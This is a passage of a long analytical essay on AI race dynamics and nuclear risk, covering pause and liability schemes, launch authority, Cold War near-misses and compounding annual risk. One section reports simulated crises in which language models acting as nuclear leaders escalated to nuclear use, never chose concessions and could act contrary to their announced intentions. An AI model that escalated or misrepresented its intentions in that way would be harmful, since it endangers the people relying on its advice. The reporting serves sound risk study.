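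With these numbers, a country should pause if its rival does, provided that catastrophe is at least 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. If catastrophe is at least 8.9 times as bad, the country should pause even if its rival races, so the dilemma disappears. Few people would doubt that human extinction is that bad, but the result depends on the 18%. If a country that paused had no chance of winning, the catastrophe would cancel out again, as in Tan's model.

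Roussel and colleagues also find cases in which the country ahead pauses and the one behind races to overtake it. They argue that leaders and the public are becoming more worried about losing control of AI, which could make a pause more stable. Two of the researchers have ties to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until it is safe. Opinion polls that show worry are also weak evidence of how a government would act if it believed its rival was months from winning.

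In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired more than 300 people to race against each other. In each round, a player could move forward one step safely or one and a half steps unsafely. Unsafe moves earned more immediately but raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. Players made about as many unsafe moves when the maximum was 90% as when it was 60%. They were more likely to choose an unsafe move after their opponent had done so, and falling behind seemed to have a similar effect, though the evidence for that was weaker. These results suggest that people respond more to their rival than to the danger. But each player's risk was private, so the experiment did not test how people race when a disaster would hit both sides.

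### Should a country race?

Racing has influential supporters. In July 2026 Donald Trump said of the AI race that "Whoever wins that race, is probably going to win, period", according to the Asia Research Institute's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026).

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, summarize the case for racing before arguing against it. Supporters of racing say that AGI is possible soon, that other countries are racing or soon will be, and that whoever controls AGI first could dominate everyone else militarily. They think it matters a great deal who gets there first, particularly if the alternative is a dictatorship. They add that safe AGI could cure diseases and make people much richer, so delay would mean more deaths. They also argue that safety researchers need advanced AI to study, and may need its help, so slowing AI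 down would slow safety research too.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that racing leaves less time for safety work at each stage, and that some dangers would remain even if AI did what its makers wanted. A dictator could misuse it, for example, or a country about to lose the race might start a war to prevent its rival from winning. Laws, treaties and public debate cannot keep up with software development, and a safety test is of little use if a government feels unable to stop when an AI fails it.

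They also doubt that winning would bring as much as supporters of racing expect. A small lead might bring no decisive military advantage, and a large one may be hard to keep because rivals can steal the AI, copy its methods or sabotage the data centres that run it. If winning brings less, a country gives up less by holding back.

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the assumption that makes the race to AGI worth winning also makes it more likely to lead to a great-power war. If AGI would give one country total military dominance, its rivals have a strong reason to attack before it is finished. Katzke and Futerman see the problem as one of trust instead of a prisoner's dilemma. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, is more pessimistic. Root starts with a single-round game between the United States and China and finds that both end up sabotaging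 each other, though cooperation would bring the most economic growth.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on whether a country should race if its rival is certain to race regardless. They think no rival is certain to do so, and that a country's own racing helps persuade others to join in. In 2025 they argued that the race to AGI had not really begun, which is harder to maintain now that an American president talks openly about winning it. But even a rival who is racing today might stop under the right agreement, so their wider point that no rival is certain to race still holds.

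The case against racing seems stronger to me as long as there is some chance of mutual restraint, because the possible loss is much larger than the possible gain. The case is much weaker for a government with good evidence that its rival is about to deploy and will not stop. That government would still have to ask whether rushing would add to the danger, and whether it has mistaken its fear of the rival for evidence.

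### Making the deployer pay

Tan doubts that voluntary pauses would work and proposes changing the payoffs instead. One way is to penalize the country or company that deploys but not its rival, so that the penalty would not cancel out.

If each country would lose 100 in a disaster, someone who counted both countries' losses would want no deployment unless the prize was above 220. Raising the racing threshold from 20 to 220 would require the deployer to face an extra liability of 200 if the AGI is unsafe, twice each country's loss from the disaster. A smaller liability of 20 would still help, raising the threshold to 40.

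Nobody could collect damages after human extinction, so Tan wants the deployer to deposit the money with an independent custodian beforehand. The custodian would keep it if the deployer went ahead without a safety certificate, whether or not a disaster followed. This scheme is better than Tan's formula implies, because the formula counts the liability only when the AGI turns out to be unsafe, which happens half the time in this example. If the deployer is sure to lose the deposit by skipping certification, a deposit of 100 deters as much as a liability of 200.

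Tan accepts that no country or company could deposit a sum equal to the cost of global ruin. The calculation also leaves out everyone outside the two racing countries, which in a race between the United States and China would be about four-fifths of humanity. A government could require deposits from its own companies, but no court or custodian has power over both the US and Chinese governments. And a country that expects AGI to give it control of the world may be willing to lose its deposit.

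The threat of sabotage works in a similar way, since it targets whoever is about to deploy. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum discuss a proposal by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues in which rivals would threaten to disable any project that gets too close to superintelligence, with cyberattacks first and missiles as a last resort. This would bring back something like nuclear deterrence, along with many of its problems. A country might bomb a data centre because of a false report, and the threat would stop working if developers no longer needed large data centres.

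### Sharing the prize

Tan's other remedy is to promise the loser a share of the winner's gains, which makes coming second less frightening. A small share has little effect. In the same example, giving the follower a quarter of the prize raises the racing threshold only from 20 to 40. Reaching the safer threshold of 220 requires a share of about 45%. If the loss from a disaster is 1,000, the share has to be 49.5%, which is almost an equal split between the two countries.

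A promise to share the gains from winning is hard to trust because the winner has to keep it after the race is over. A court can enforce a company's contract, but a country with complete military dominance could simply refuse to share. The promise is most believable when the winner's advantage is limited, because the winner still has something to lose by cheating, but that is also when sharing is least necessary. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that rivals could merge their projects or share discoveries during the race, which would leave less to promise for later.

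Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, suggest preparing for the transition to AGI by making the systems that AI depends on more resilient. They draw on the changes that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. A country that could survive coming second would have less reason to rush and would not have to rely on the winner's generosity. But this resilience would not help against an AGI that killed everyone.

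Countries would also need to know what their rivals were doing. Abraham and colleagues think ways of verifying restraint could make cooperation more likely. Tan agrees that monitoring would help while both sides were years from deployment, because neither would have to fear a surprise. But monitoring could do harm close to deployment, since a country that saw its rival about to finish might deploy an unsafe system in desperation. Tan therefore wants to combine monitoring with prize-sharing. Armstrong and colleagues found a similar danger in knowing that a race is close.

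### Would a smaller disaster slow the race?

Some people hope that a limited AI disaster would frighten governments into cooperating, as a nuclear power station accident might. Tan's examples include a financial crash caused by automated trading and an AI system that cuts power to hospitals while balancing an electricity grid. Tan thinks such a "warning shot" would not be enough by itself. It might convince leaders that a larger disaster would be worse than they had thought, but the size of that disaster cancels out.

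However, leaders would probably also learn something about how likely a disaster is. Tan's racing threshold depends on the chance of safe deployment, even when the cost of disaster has no effect. If an accident lowered leaders' estimate of that chance from 50% to 10%, the threshold would rise from 20 to 100. If the accident also persuaded each country that there was a 10% chance its rival would hold back, and a disaster would cost 1,000, the threshold would rise to 1,000.

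An accident could also speed up the race. If each government concluded that its rival was the careless one, the saviour premium would grow, and both might hurry to deploy first. Much would depend on whose system failed and whether the other side believed it could have made the same mistake. Tan does accept that a severe enough accident might lead governments to adopt liability rules or prize-sharing.

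Fear of catastrophe has already had some effect, even without a catastrophe. In September 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies made new commitments as part of a proposed slowdown, according to the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026). The Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reported that worries about catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of the agenda for the two presidents' next meeting. Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026), in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous*, wrote that neither country was ready to slow down but they still had plenty to discuss.

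Later that month the two governments agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with a meeting due by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. They also agreed on a channel for AI incidents, as Stan (2026) reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. Talking is much easier than slowing down, so a country that meant to race could take part in both the dialogue and the channel. But the channel might still be useful, because one country's accident can make its rival more careful only if the rival knows about it.

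## How much can depend on one person's decision?

Models of arms races and crises usually treat a country as a single player. For American nuclear weapons this is almost literally true, because the president can order their use without anyone else's agreement. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Authority to Launch Nuclear Forces* (2024), neither Congress nor the military can overrule the order, even if no enemy has attacked.

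The US president's power to decide whether to use nuclear weapons began as a restraint on generals. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) traces it to August 1945, when Harry Truman, who had played little part in planning the attack on Hiroshima, took control of any further use of atomic bombs. The National Security Council made presidential control written policy in 1948.

### How an American president would order a launch

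If Russia fired missiles at the United States, satellites would detect the heat of their engines almost at once. Officers at command centres in Colorado, Nebraska and the Pentagon would judge how far to trust the warning and bring increasingly senior people into a conference call. If the attack looked massive, they would probably call the president immediately. Ground radars could confirm the missiles about ten minutes after launch.

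Missiles from Russia take about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and missiles from a submarine near the American coast might take half that. Analysts estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to decide, after allowing time for detection, briefing and transmitting the order.

A military aide always stays near the president with a briefcase containing a short list of prepared attacks. The president can choose one, ask for something else or wait. To order an attack, the president proves their identity with a code on a plastic card. After a gunman shot Ronald Reagan in 1981, hospital staff threw away Reagan's clothes with the card inside, and the FBI later found it in a bin.

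The Pentagon can turn the order into a coded message of about 150 characters and send it within a minute. Land-based missiles can leave their silos two minutes after the crews receive the message. Submarines can fire in about 15 minutes, and nobody can recall a missile once it has launched.

The crews can check that the order is genuine, but not whether there is a good reason for it. Five crews of two officers control each squadron of 50 missiles, and the missiles launch if any two crews turn their keys. Requiring two crews stops a single rogue crew from launching, but it does little to restrain a president. Even if each crew had a 50% chance of refusing the order, at least two would obey 81% of the time.

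Officers at the top could do more, especially if a president ordered an attack outside a crisis, when there would be no deadline. Robert Kehler, a general who once commanded American nuclear forces, told Knight-Boyle that senior officers would ask questions and call in advisers. They also have a duty to refuse an illegal order, although the Congressional Research Service thinks legal doubts would more likely lead to consultation and a changed order. In 1974 the defense secretary, James Schlesinger, was so worried about Richard Nixon's behaviour that he told officers to check any launch order with him or Henry Kissinger, though they had no legal obligation to do so.

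Greg Weaver, a former Pentagon official, worries more about a president who becomes erratic during a war. Advisers would then have less time to object, and it would be easier to argue that a nuclear strike was lawful.

### When commanders could decide

For much of the Cold War, some American commanders could use nuclear weapons without asking the president first. Dwight Eisenhower gave air defence forces this authority in 1956. In 1959 he approved instructions that let certain commanders respond to a major attack if they could not reach him in time. Warning systems were poor and communications slow, so he feared that an order might never reach a commander under attack.

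Daniel Ellsberg studied the Pacific command system for RAND at about this time. In *The Doomsday Machine* (2017), he recalled learning that the admiral in charge there had passed similar authority to his own subordinates, because atmospheric disturbances often cut their radio contact with Hawaii. Each delegation made sense to the person making it, but together they gave more people the power to start a nuclear war.

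In January 1961, John Kennedy's adviser McGeorge Bundy warned him that a commander who faced a large Russian attack and could not reach the president might start a nuclear war. Kennedy left the instructions that allowed this in place. Until 1968, standing orders called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China, whichever was responsible, if the president died or disappeared during an attack on the United States. Lyndon Johnson changed those orders after every adviser at a meeting urged him to.

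The last known delegation, which covered the air defence of North America, ended in 1992. Some missile submarine crews could physically launch without a code from outside until 1997.

*The Finger on the Button* (Lewis and Tertrais, 2019) describes the dilemma behind these changes. Governments want to be sure nobody launches without permission, but they also want to be able to launch under any conditions, including a surprise attack that kills the leader.

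### The Russian system and Perimeter

Russian law and military doctrine give the president the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the Federation of American Scientists, but he probably cannot act alone. The defence minister and the chief of the General Staff also have nuclear briefcases. According to the online magazine War on the Rocks, most reporting suggests that a launch requires at least two of the three briefcases, including the president's.

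According to *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025), the Soviet Union designed its launch procedure so that leaders could wait before ordering a strike. In peacetime, the system could not physically carry out a launch order. If a warning looked serious, the leaders would hold a conference call and could send a "preliminary command", which switched on the channels for a later order. They would then normally wait until sensors detected nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. Soviet radars gave too little warning for leaders to rely on launching earlier, and planners expected enough missiles to survive an attack.

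The weakness was that the first explosions might kill everyone who could give the final order. Perimeter partly addressed this by using missiles that would fly over the country and transmit the launch order directly to the silos. After a preliminary command, a reserve command post could use such a system only if it confirmed nuclear explosions and lost contact with both the leaders and the General Staff.

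Despite its nickname, the "Dead Hand", Perimeter still needed someone in the chain of command to decide to launch, unlike Kahn's Doomsday Machine. Soviet officials discussed a fully automatic mode in the 1980s, but Podvig finds that it lacked support among the leadership and that the system never operated that way. Perimeter may have made a hasty launch less likely, since a leader who trusted it had less reason to fire before the first warhead landed.

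Russia may now be more willing to launch on a warning alone. Since 2020 its published doctrine has allowed it to use nuclear weapons after receiving "reliable data" on a missile launch against Russia or its allies. Podvig suspects that the basic procedure hasn't changed since Soviet times and that the wording is partly meant to keep enemies guessing. If the procedure has changed, false alarms are now more dangerous.

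### The submarine B-59, October 1962

During the Cuban missile crisis, the decision to use a nuclear weapon could have fallen to a submarine captain. Four Soviet diesel submarines had sailed towards Cuba, each with one nuclear torpedo that the Americans hunting them did not know about. The crews suffered extreme temperatures and equipment breakdowns, according to documents published by the National Security Archive (2012), a research organisation in Washington. On 27 October American ships dropped practice depth charges to signal one of the submarines, B-59, to surface. Its batteries were nearly flat, and it surfaced that night.

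The captain, Valentin Savitsky, climbed to the conning tower and found searchlights shining in his eyes, destroyers close by, and aircraft firing cannon as they passed 20 to 30 metres overhead. Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, was with him. The National Security Archive (2022) published a translation of Arkhipov's only known public account, from 1997. Arkhipov said there that a captain in that position could have believed he was under attack, dived and used his weapons. He avoided discussing the nuclear torpedo and did not mention his own part in what happened.

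Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the submarines, said in 2012 that Savitsky thought war had begun, ordered an urgent dive and called for the nuclear torpedo. But a signals officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway, Ketov said, and Arkhipov saw that the Americans were signalling, not attacking, and called the captain back. By Ketov's account, the order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

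A different version became public in 2002 at a conference in Havana. The Lawrence Journal-World's *Papers* reported that year that Savitsky told the torpedo officer to assemble the weapon while the submarine was still underwater. Arkhipov objected that the condition for firing it, a ruptured hull, had not been met, and Savitsky gave way and surfaced.

The two versions differ on where the argument took place and whether the order got through. Neither Ketov nor Vadim Orlov, the officer on B-59 who first revealed the story, was on the conning tower. Some historians doubt that Savitsky ever came close to firing. Neither version includes the formal vote among three officers that popular retellings often describe. But in both versions Arkhipov calmed the captain, and he was on only one of the four submarines.

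One torpedo might have destroyed American ships, though it could not have ended humanity. Kennedy would then have had to decide how to respond to the attack, on what was already the most dangerous day of the crisis.

### Petrov's false alarm, September 1983

On the night of 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning satellite system reported a missile launch from the United States, and a few minutes later several more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the satellite command centre south of Moscow, had his crew check the computers, and the crew found no fault. But operators could look at the satellite's picture directly, and it showed no missiles. Petrov reported the warning as a false alarm.

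He also doubted the warning because a real American attack would hardly begin with a handful of missiles, and the satellite system had been in service for less than a year. Investigators later found that the system's software had misread a signal in difficult lighting.

Podvig thinks the usual account, in which Petrov saved the world, exaggerates the danger. Petrov had no power to launch anything, and the computer seems to have sent its alarm to the General Staff automatically, so the decision was not his. Officers there had seen false alarms before and would probably have recognised this one. If they had believed it, the leaders would next have given the preliminary command and waited for explosions, which would not have come.

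Podvig's case is strong on procedure but less convincing about how people would have acted. Relations between the superpowers were extremely tense that autumn, and few documents about Soviet nuclear incidents are available. Nobody knows what frightened leaders would have done if Petrov had told them the attack was real.

### The Norwegian rocket, January 1995

On 25 January 1995, a Russian radar detected a large rocket rising from northern Norway. Scientists had launched it to study the upper atmosphere. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice apparently never reached the radar's operators, and the rocket was much bigger than any launched from the site before.

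The Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Command and Control* gives a dramatic account in which all three nuclear briefcases went on alert. Boris Yeltsin and his advisers followed the rocket on their screens for about eight minutes, until perhaps two minutes before a deadline for deciding. Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his briefcase.

Podvig doubts that anyone activated the briefcases. No knowledgeable source without a stake in the story has confirmed it, and some evidence suggests that officials only demonstrated one to Yeltsin the day after the launch. Even if he did use it, the procedure again allowed only a preliminary command at that stage, and there is no account of him giving one. Relations with the United States were also fairly good, which made a surprise attack hard to believe. Norway later changed how it announces launches.

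### Sixty incidents and no agreed score

*A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018), written for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, collects 60 incidents, including these three. One is the use of nuclear weapons in 1945, and the others include wars, political crises, military exercises, computer faults and accidents with bombs. In 1962 a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a bear climbing the fence and set off a sabotage alarm. At another base, in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned the alarm into an order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off, and an officer had to drive onto the runway to stop them. In 2018 an emergency worker in Hawaii pressed the wrong button and sent the whole state a false warning of an incoming missile.

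Baum and colleagues define a state's "inclination" to use nuclear weapons and a "threshold" it must cross before the state uses them. They call an incident close if the gap between the two becomes small. But nobody can measure either quantity, and historians disagree about what people such as Savitsky intended, so the researchers did not score the incidents.

The missing scores could greatly change an estimate of the danger. If each of the 59 other incidents had a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending in nuclear war, the chance that at least one would do so was about 0.6%. If each had a 1 in 100 chance, it was about 45%. A long list of incidents is therefore little help in judging the danger unless someone can also estimate how close each came to nuclear war.

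The political scientist Andrew Bennett points out that governments keep many records secret, so there have probably been more close calls than the public knows about.

### More deciders or more vetoes?

In the mid-1970s a technical fault sent an order to go on alert to about thirty Soviet missile command centres. All but one recognised the mistake, but one put its unit on alert. When many people can act separately, the group is only as careful as its least careful member. If each of n people has an independent probability p of making a fatal mistake, the chance that at least one does is

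1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each captain of the four submarines near Cuba, acting alone, had a 2% chance of mistakenly deciding to make a nuclear attack, the chance of at least one such attack would have been 7.8%. If each captain had also needed the consent of a second officer, who would wrongly agree one time in ten, the chance would have fallen to 0.8%.

If a launch requires a second person's consent, that person can also block a justified response. Suppose a president and two other officials each have a 10% chance of wanting to launch on a false alarm, and a 90% chance of being alive, in contact and willing to retaliate after a real attack.

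| Who can order a launch | Launch on a false alarm | Retaliation after a real attack |
|---|---|---|
| The president alone | 10% | 90% |
| Any one of the three | 27.1% | 99.9% |
| All three together | 0.1% | 72.9% |
| The president with either of the others | 1.9% | 89.1% |

The rule in the last row, which resembles the reported Russian one, appears to prevent four-fifths of mistaken launches while barely reducing the chance of retaliation. But the calculation assumes that the three people decide independently. In reality, they might be looking at the same faulty data, and a minister who owes their job to the president may be afraid to disagree. If the other two always follow the president, the chance of a mistaken launch goes back to 10%.

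Retaliation does not have to be certain to deter an attack. When an attacker has far more to lose than to gain, even the 72.9% chance in the third row is ample. As weapons become more destructive, a veto weakens deterrence less and becomes more useful as a guard against mistakes. But an attacker might prevent any response by killing one of the people whose consent is needed. Knight-Boyle raises a similar objection to giving a second American official a veto, because that person might be dead, out of reach or unable to agree with the president.

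The objection is weaker when no attack is under way. In January 2025 Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu reintroduced a bill that would require Congress to approve any American first use of nuclear weapons. Two security experts, Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman, would instead have the defense secretary certify that an order is valid and the attorney general that it is legal, except during an enemy attack. Knight-Boyle thinks these proposals would lead to disputes about when an attack has begun and about the president's constitutional powers. She concludes that sole authority may be the best available system, and that only eliminating nuclear weapons would remove its risks.

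### Good safeguards or good luck?

The world has avoided nuclear war since 1945, but people disagree about why. In a report for Chatham House, a British think tank, Benoît Pelopidas and other researchers argued that luck had played a large part. They wrote that individuals had prevented disaster on several occasions, often by disobeying their instructions. Tertrais (2017), in *“On the brink”—really?*, looked at 37 alleged crises and 12 technical incidents and concluded instead that, with rare exceptions, the people in charge had been careful, and that none of the incidents had come very close to nuclear war. Gavin (2020), in *How Dangerous?*, suggests that there has arguably been no real threat of nuclear war since the Cuban missile crisis.

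In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan argued that a clean safety record can be misleading, because nuclear forces are so complicated, and their parts so closely connected, that small faults can combine in ways nobody foresaw. Safeguards add to the complexity. For example, the alarm at Duluth was a safety measure, but it nearly caused nuclear-armed aircraft to take off.

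The B-59 case is the strongest evidence for luck. The captain was cut off from Moscow and had the weapon on board, and he may have been stopped by a blocked stairway and the skilled judgement of Arkhipov, an officer who happened to be on his submarine. Petrov's case is better evidence for safeguards. Assessing alarms was his job, so he did not disobey anyone by calling the alarm false, and several other people would have had to make mistakes before anyone fired a missile.

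Radchenko argues in *The use and abuse of the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2025) that both countries have much better procedures now than in 1962. For example, a captain in Savitsky's position today would need a code to unlock his weapons. But locks do not help if the president is misinformed. Podvig notes that Soviet officers dismissed false alarms partly because they knew their equipment was unreliable and thought a surprise attack was unlikely. During a war, officers with better equipment might be slower to doubt its warnings.

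### What AI models did in simulated crises

Leaders may soon turn to AI for advice in a crisis, if they have not already. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each pair of models met six times, and each model also played a copy of itself. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match what they had announced. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one to represent an accident, and the opponent could not tell that the action was unintended.

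| Model | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons or went further | Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 14% |

Gemini chose all-out war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because an accident escalated an already extreme choice. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing badly.

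GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games but in every game with a deadline, where a player who was behind had nothing to lose by gambling. In one game, it described a nuclear attack as strictly limited to military targets, but an accident then turned the attack into all-out war.

The results are a good reason not to assume that an AI adviser will be cautious, but they do not show how often a model would recommend nuclear use to a real president. The models were told to act as leaders in a game that somebody had to win, and no real people died. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so the deadline may not explain the whole change. No human players took part for comparison, although Payne cites earlier work by Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were more aggressive than national security experts. All three models have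 been replaced by newer ones, which may behave differently.

An adviser can do harm without being in command. A president with less than ten minutes to decide may have no time to question a confident recommendation, particularly if the system that made it also interpreted the warning data.

### Promises to keep humans in control

Several nuclear powers have promised that people, not machines, will decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France did so in 2022, and in November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision. Russia joined neither statement, though its doctrine reserves the decision for its president. These political promises are not treaties, and no country can inspect another's command software.

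The promises are easiest to keep if they require only that a human make the decision, since a president who approves whatever a computer recommends would meet that requirement. Petrov could do more than accept the computer's warning because he had a picture to compare it with and his own reasons to doubt it.

Governments may also be tempted to give up some control on purpose. Payne cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz that suggest people may find a nuclear threat more believable when an automated system would carry it out. A leader who wanted to make a suicidal threat credible could therefore see human control as a weakness.

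## Does a small yearly risk make catastrophe inevitable?

Officers such as Petrov may judge nearly every false alarm correctly, but somebody has to keep doing so for as long as nuclear weapons exist. Let p be the annual risk, the probability of a catastrophe in a given year if none has happened before. If p never changes, the chance of at least one catastrophe in n years is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, the same formula as for n people who could each make a fatal mistake. A 1% annual risk gives about a 63% chance within a century. Adding up a hundred risks of 1% would give 100%, which is too high because it counts a century with two wars twice.

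| Annual risk | Chance within 10 years | Within 100 years | Within 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | 99.996% |
| 3% | 26% | 95% | almost 100% |

If the yearly risk of catastrophe stays constant and above zero, the cumulative chance approaches certainty, but this can take a very long time. At 1% a year, the cumulative chance reaches one half after 69 years. At 0.01%, that takes about 6,900 years, which is longer than writing has existed.

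The arithmetic also changes if nobody knows what the yearly risk is. Suppose someone thinks it is equally likely to be 0.01% or 2%. The average is about 1%, and a known risk of 1% a year would give a 63% chance of catastrophe within a century. But the low figure gives a 1% chance and the high one 87%, so the overall chance is 44%.

### A risk that keeps falling

Humanity can have a good chance of escaping catastrophe for ever even if the annual risk never reaches zero. In *The Probability of Nuclear War*, Avenhaus, Fichtner and colleagues (1989) calculated that if the annual risk falls by the same proportion every year, the eventual probability of war stays below 1, whatever the starting risk.

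For example, a yearly risk that starts at 1% and falls by 5% each year is 0.95% in the second year and about 0.90% in the third. The yearly risks never add up to more than 0.01 / 0.05, or 20%. After correcting for double counting, the chance of catastrophe over all future time is about 18%, and nearly all of it comes in the first 50 years.

| Starting annual risk | No fall | Falls 1% a year | Falls 5% a year | Falls 10% a year |
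|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 100% | 39% | 9.5% | 4.9% |
| 1% | 100% | 63% | 18% | 9.5% |
| 3% | 100% | 95% | 45% | 26% |

Halving the starting yearly risk lowers the chance of an eventual catastrophe about as much as doubling how fast the risk falls. But if the risk never falls again after it is halved, the halving only delays the catastrophe.

Avenhaus and colleagues also found that war is still certain in the end if the yearly reductions in risk shrink at a constant rate. Suppose governments cut a 1% yearly risk by 5% in the first year and 4.75% in the second, with each cut 5% smaller than the last. The yearly risk then levels off at about 0.36%, so the cumulative risk keeps growing. Governments that made the easy reforms first and then lost interest could produce this pattern.

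It would be hard to keep the risk falling by 5% every year. At that rate, a 1% yearly risk would take about 90 years to reach 0.01%. The number of warheads in the world has fallen by about 4% a year on average since 1986, but nobody has shown that the risk of war fell with it.

### Why each generation might keep the bomb

In *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise*, Rendall (2022) argues that nuclear deterrence must fail eventually unless something fundamental changes. To avoid failure, every part of the system would have to work without a fatal error for the rest of history. Some people object that nuclear war, unlike an asteroid impact, is under human control. Rendall replies that if a city has ten murders a year, we can be confident that someone will be murdered there in the next decade, even though every murderer has a choice.

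Rendall also thinks people draw too sharp a line between skill and luck. Passengers usually arrive safely because of good pilots and engineering, but planes still crash occasionally. The first nuclear war might be small, but Rendall finds it no more plausible that states will keep every nuclear war limited for ever than that they will avoid all of them.

Rendall argues that governments accept this danger partly because deterrence is a "front-loaded good", a term the philosopher Stephen Gardiner uses for things like fossil fuels, whose benefits come early and whose harms come late. Nuclear-armed countries immediately get status and, many people believe, protection from conventional war. A nuclear war may come long after the people who enjoyed these benefits have died. If the risk is 0.1% a year, there is a 92% chance that no nuclear war will happen in the next 80 years.

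Suppose deterrence gives each 30-year generation 10 units of benefit, and a nuclear war would do 50 units of harm to the generation that suffers it and 1,000 to all later generations combined. With an annual risk of 0.5%, the chance of war in one generation is 14%. The expected harm to that generation is 7, less than the benefit of 10, so keeping the weapons looks worthwhile if it considers only itself. Including the harm to later generations raises the expected harm to 147. Each generation that considers only itself can reach the same conclusion and keep the weapons, until a war happens.

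Much of the harm in this example comes from damage that lasts for generations. Rendall thinks a large nuclear war could do permanent damage, and compares Cold War deterrence to Athens and Sparta risking much of the planet over their own quarrel. If survivors could rebuild in a century or two, most of the harm would fall on the people alive at the time of the war. Those people might still belong to a later generation that never agreed to the risk.

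Selfishness can't fully explain why people put off dealing with the risk of nuclear war, because many have expected to die in one themselves. In a survey of students at the University of New Hampshire in the 1980s, 44% thought the chance of nuclear war before 2000 was at least even, and 88% did not expect or want to survive one. Only 12% were involved in any issue directly related to the nuclear arms race. Other Americans told researchers that nuclear war was a worry for the distant future, whereas unemployment and inflation were problems now. Rendall thinks people put off a problem that seems neither urgent nor solvable, and that officials do the same because a war will probably not happen while they are in office.

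### Does the risk have to stay constant?

Compounding makes catastrophe inevitable only if the annual risk doesn't decline, which Scouras, in *Reflections*, considers improbable over many years. The world changes so fast that any projection of nuclear risk more than about a decade ahead is suspect. An analyst in 1935 could not have estimated the risk of nuclear war in 1962, and an analyst today may be no better able to estimate it for 2100.

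Scouras is right that nobody can know the yearly risk will stay the same, but it could change without declining. If it swung between 0.2% in quiet decades and 2% in tense ones, war would still be certain in the end. The world can escape this only if the yearly risk falls towards zero fast enough that its sum over all future years is finite, or if the danger ends altogether.

Recent events do not suggest that the risk is declining. The Global Challenges Foundation (2025), a Swedish organisation that studies global risks, reports that states seem increasingly willing to sidestep the rules against the spread of nuclear weapons, and that some have been reconsidering whether to get their own since Russia invaded Ukraine. In *A New Nuclear Age*, Roberts (2026) reports that experts warn the risk is at its highest in decades. The Doomsday Clock, which stands at 85 seconds to midnight, is poor evidence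 about nuclear war. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* uses it to show how close it thinks the world is to disaster, but Scouras points out that nobody has defined its scale, that it has also covered other dangers such as climate change since 2007, and that it did not register the Cuban missile crisis.

Rendall and Scouras disagree less than it first appears. Rendall claims only that war is inevitable if nothing is done. New technology might make nuclear weapons harmless or irrelevant, and settlements in space might protect civilisation from collapse, though Rendall acknowledges an argument that colonising space under present conditions would make catastrophe more likely. The aim would then be to survive the next few centuries rather than to make deterrence work for ever. Scouras expects the world to change, while Rendall worries that governments will use that expectation as an excuse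 to wait.

### How large is the yearly risk?

There has never been a nuclear war between nuclear-armed countries, so we can't estimate the risk of one by counting past cases. Hellman, in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, instead looks at how far events have gone towards one, a method engineers use for nuclear power stations and aircraft. Before a Concorde crashed in 2000, the airliner had a perfect safety record, but its tyres failed at least ten times as often as those of slower airliners, and more than a tenth of the failures punctured a fuel tank. Anyone who had studied these partial failures could have seen that a fatal one was likely.

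Hellman estimates that the probability of a major nuclear war is about 1% a year, within a range of a third of a percent to 3%. Hellman first rules out much higher and lower figures. A risk of 10% a year is implausible because the world got through 66 years of nuclear deterrence, which Hellman dates from 1955. A risk of 0.1% a year would mean that deterrence could probably last about a thousand years. At the past rate, that period would include 15 crises as serious as the Cuban missile crisis, and Hellman thinks at least one of them would probably end in nuclear war.

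Hellman's lower limit depends heavily on a judgement about how dangerous the Cuban crisis was. John Kennedy put the odds of war at between one in three and even, while McGeorge Bundy later put the risk of nuclear war at no more than 1 in 100. Fifteen such crises would make war almost certain at Kennedy's lower figure, but would carry only a 14% chance of nuclear war at Bundy's. If one such crisis happens every 66 years, the annual risk is about 0.5% using Kennedy's lower figure and about 0.015% using Bundy's. These calculations leave out lesser crises and accidents.

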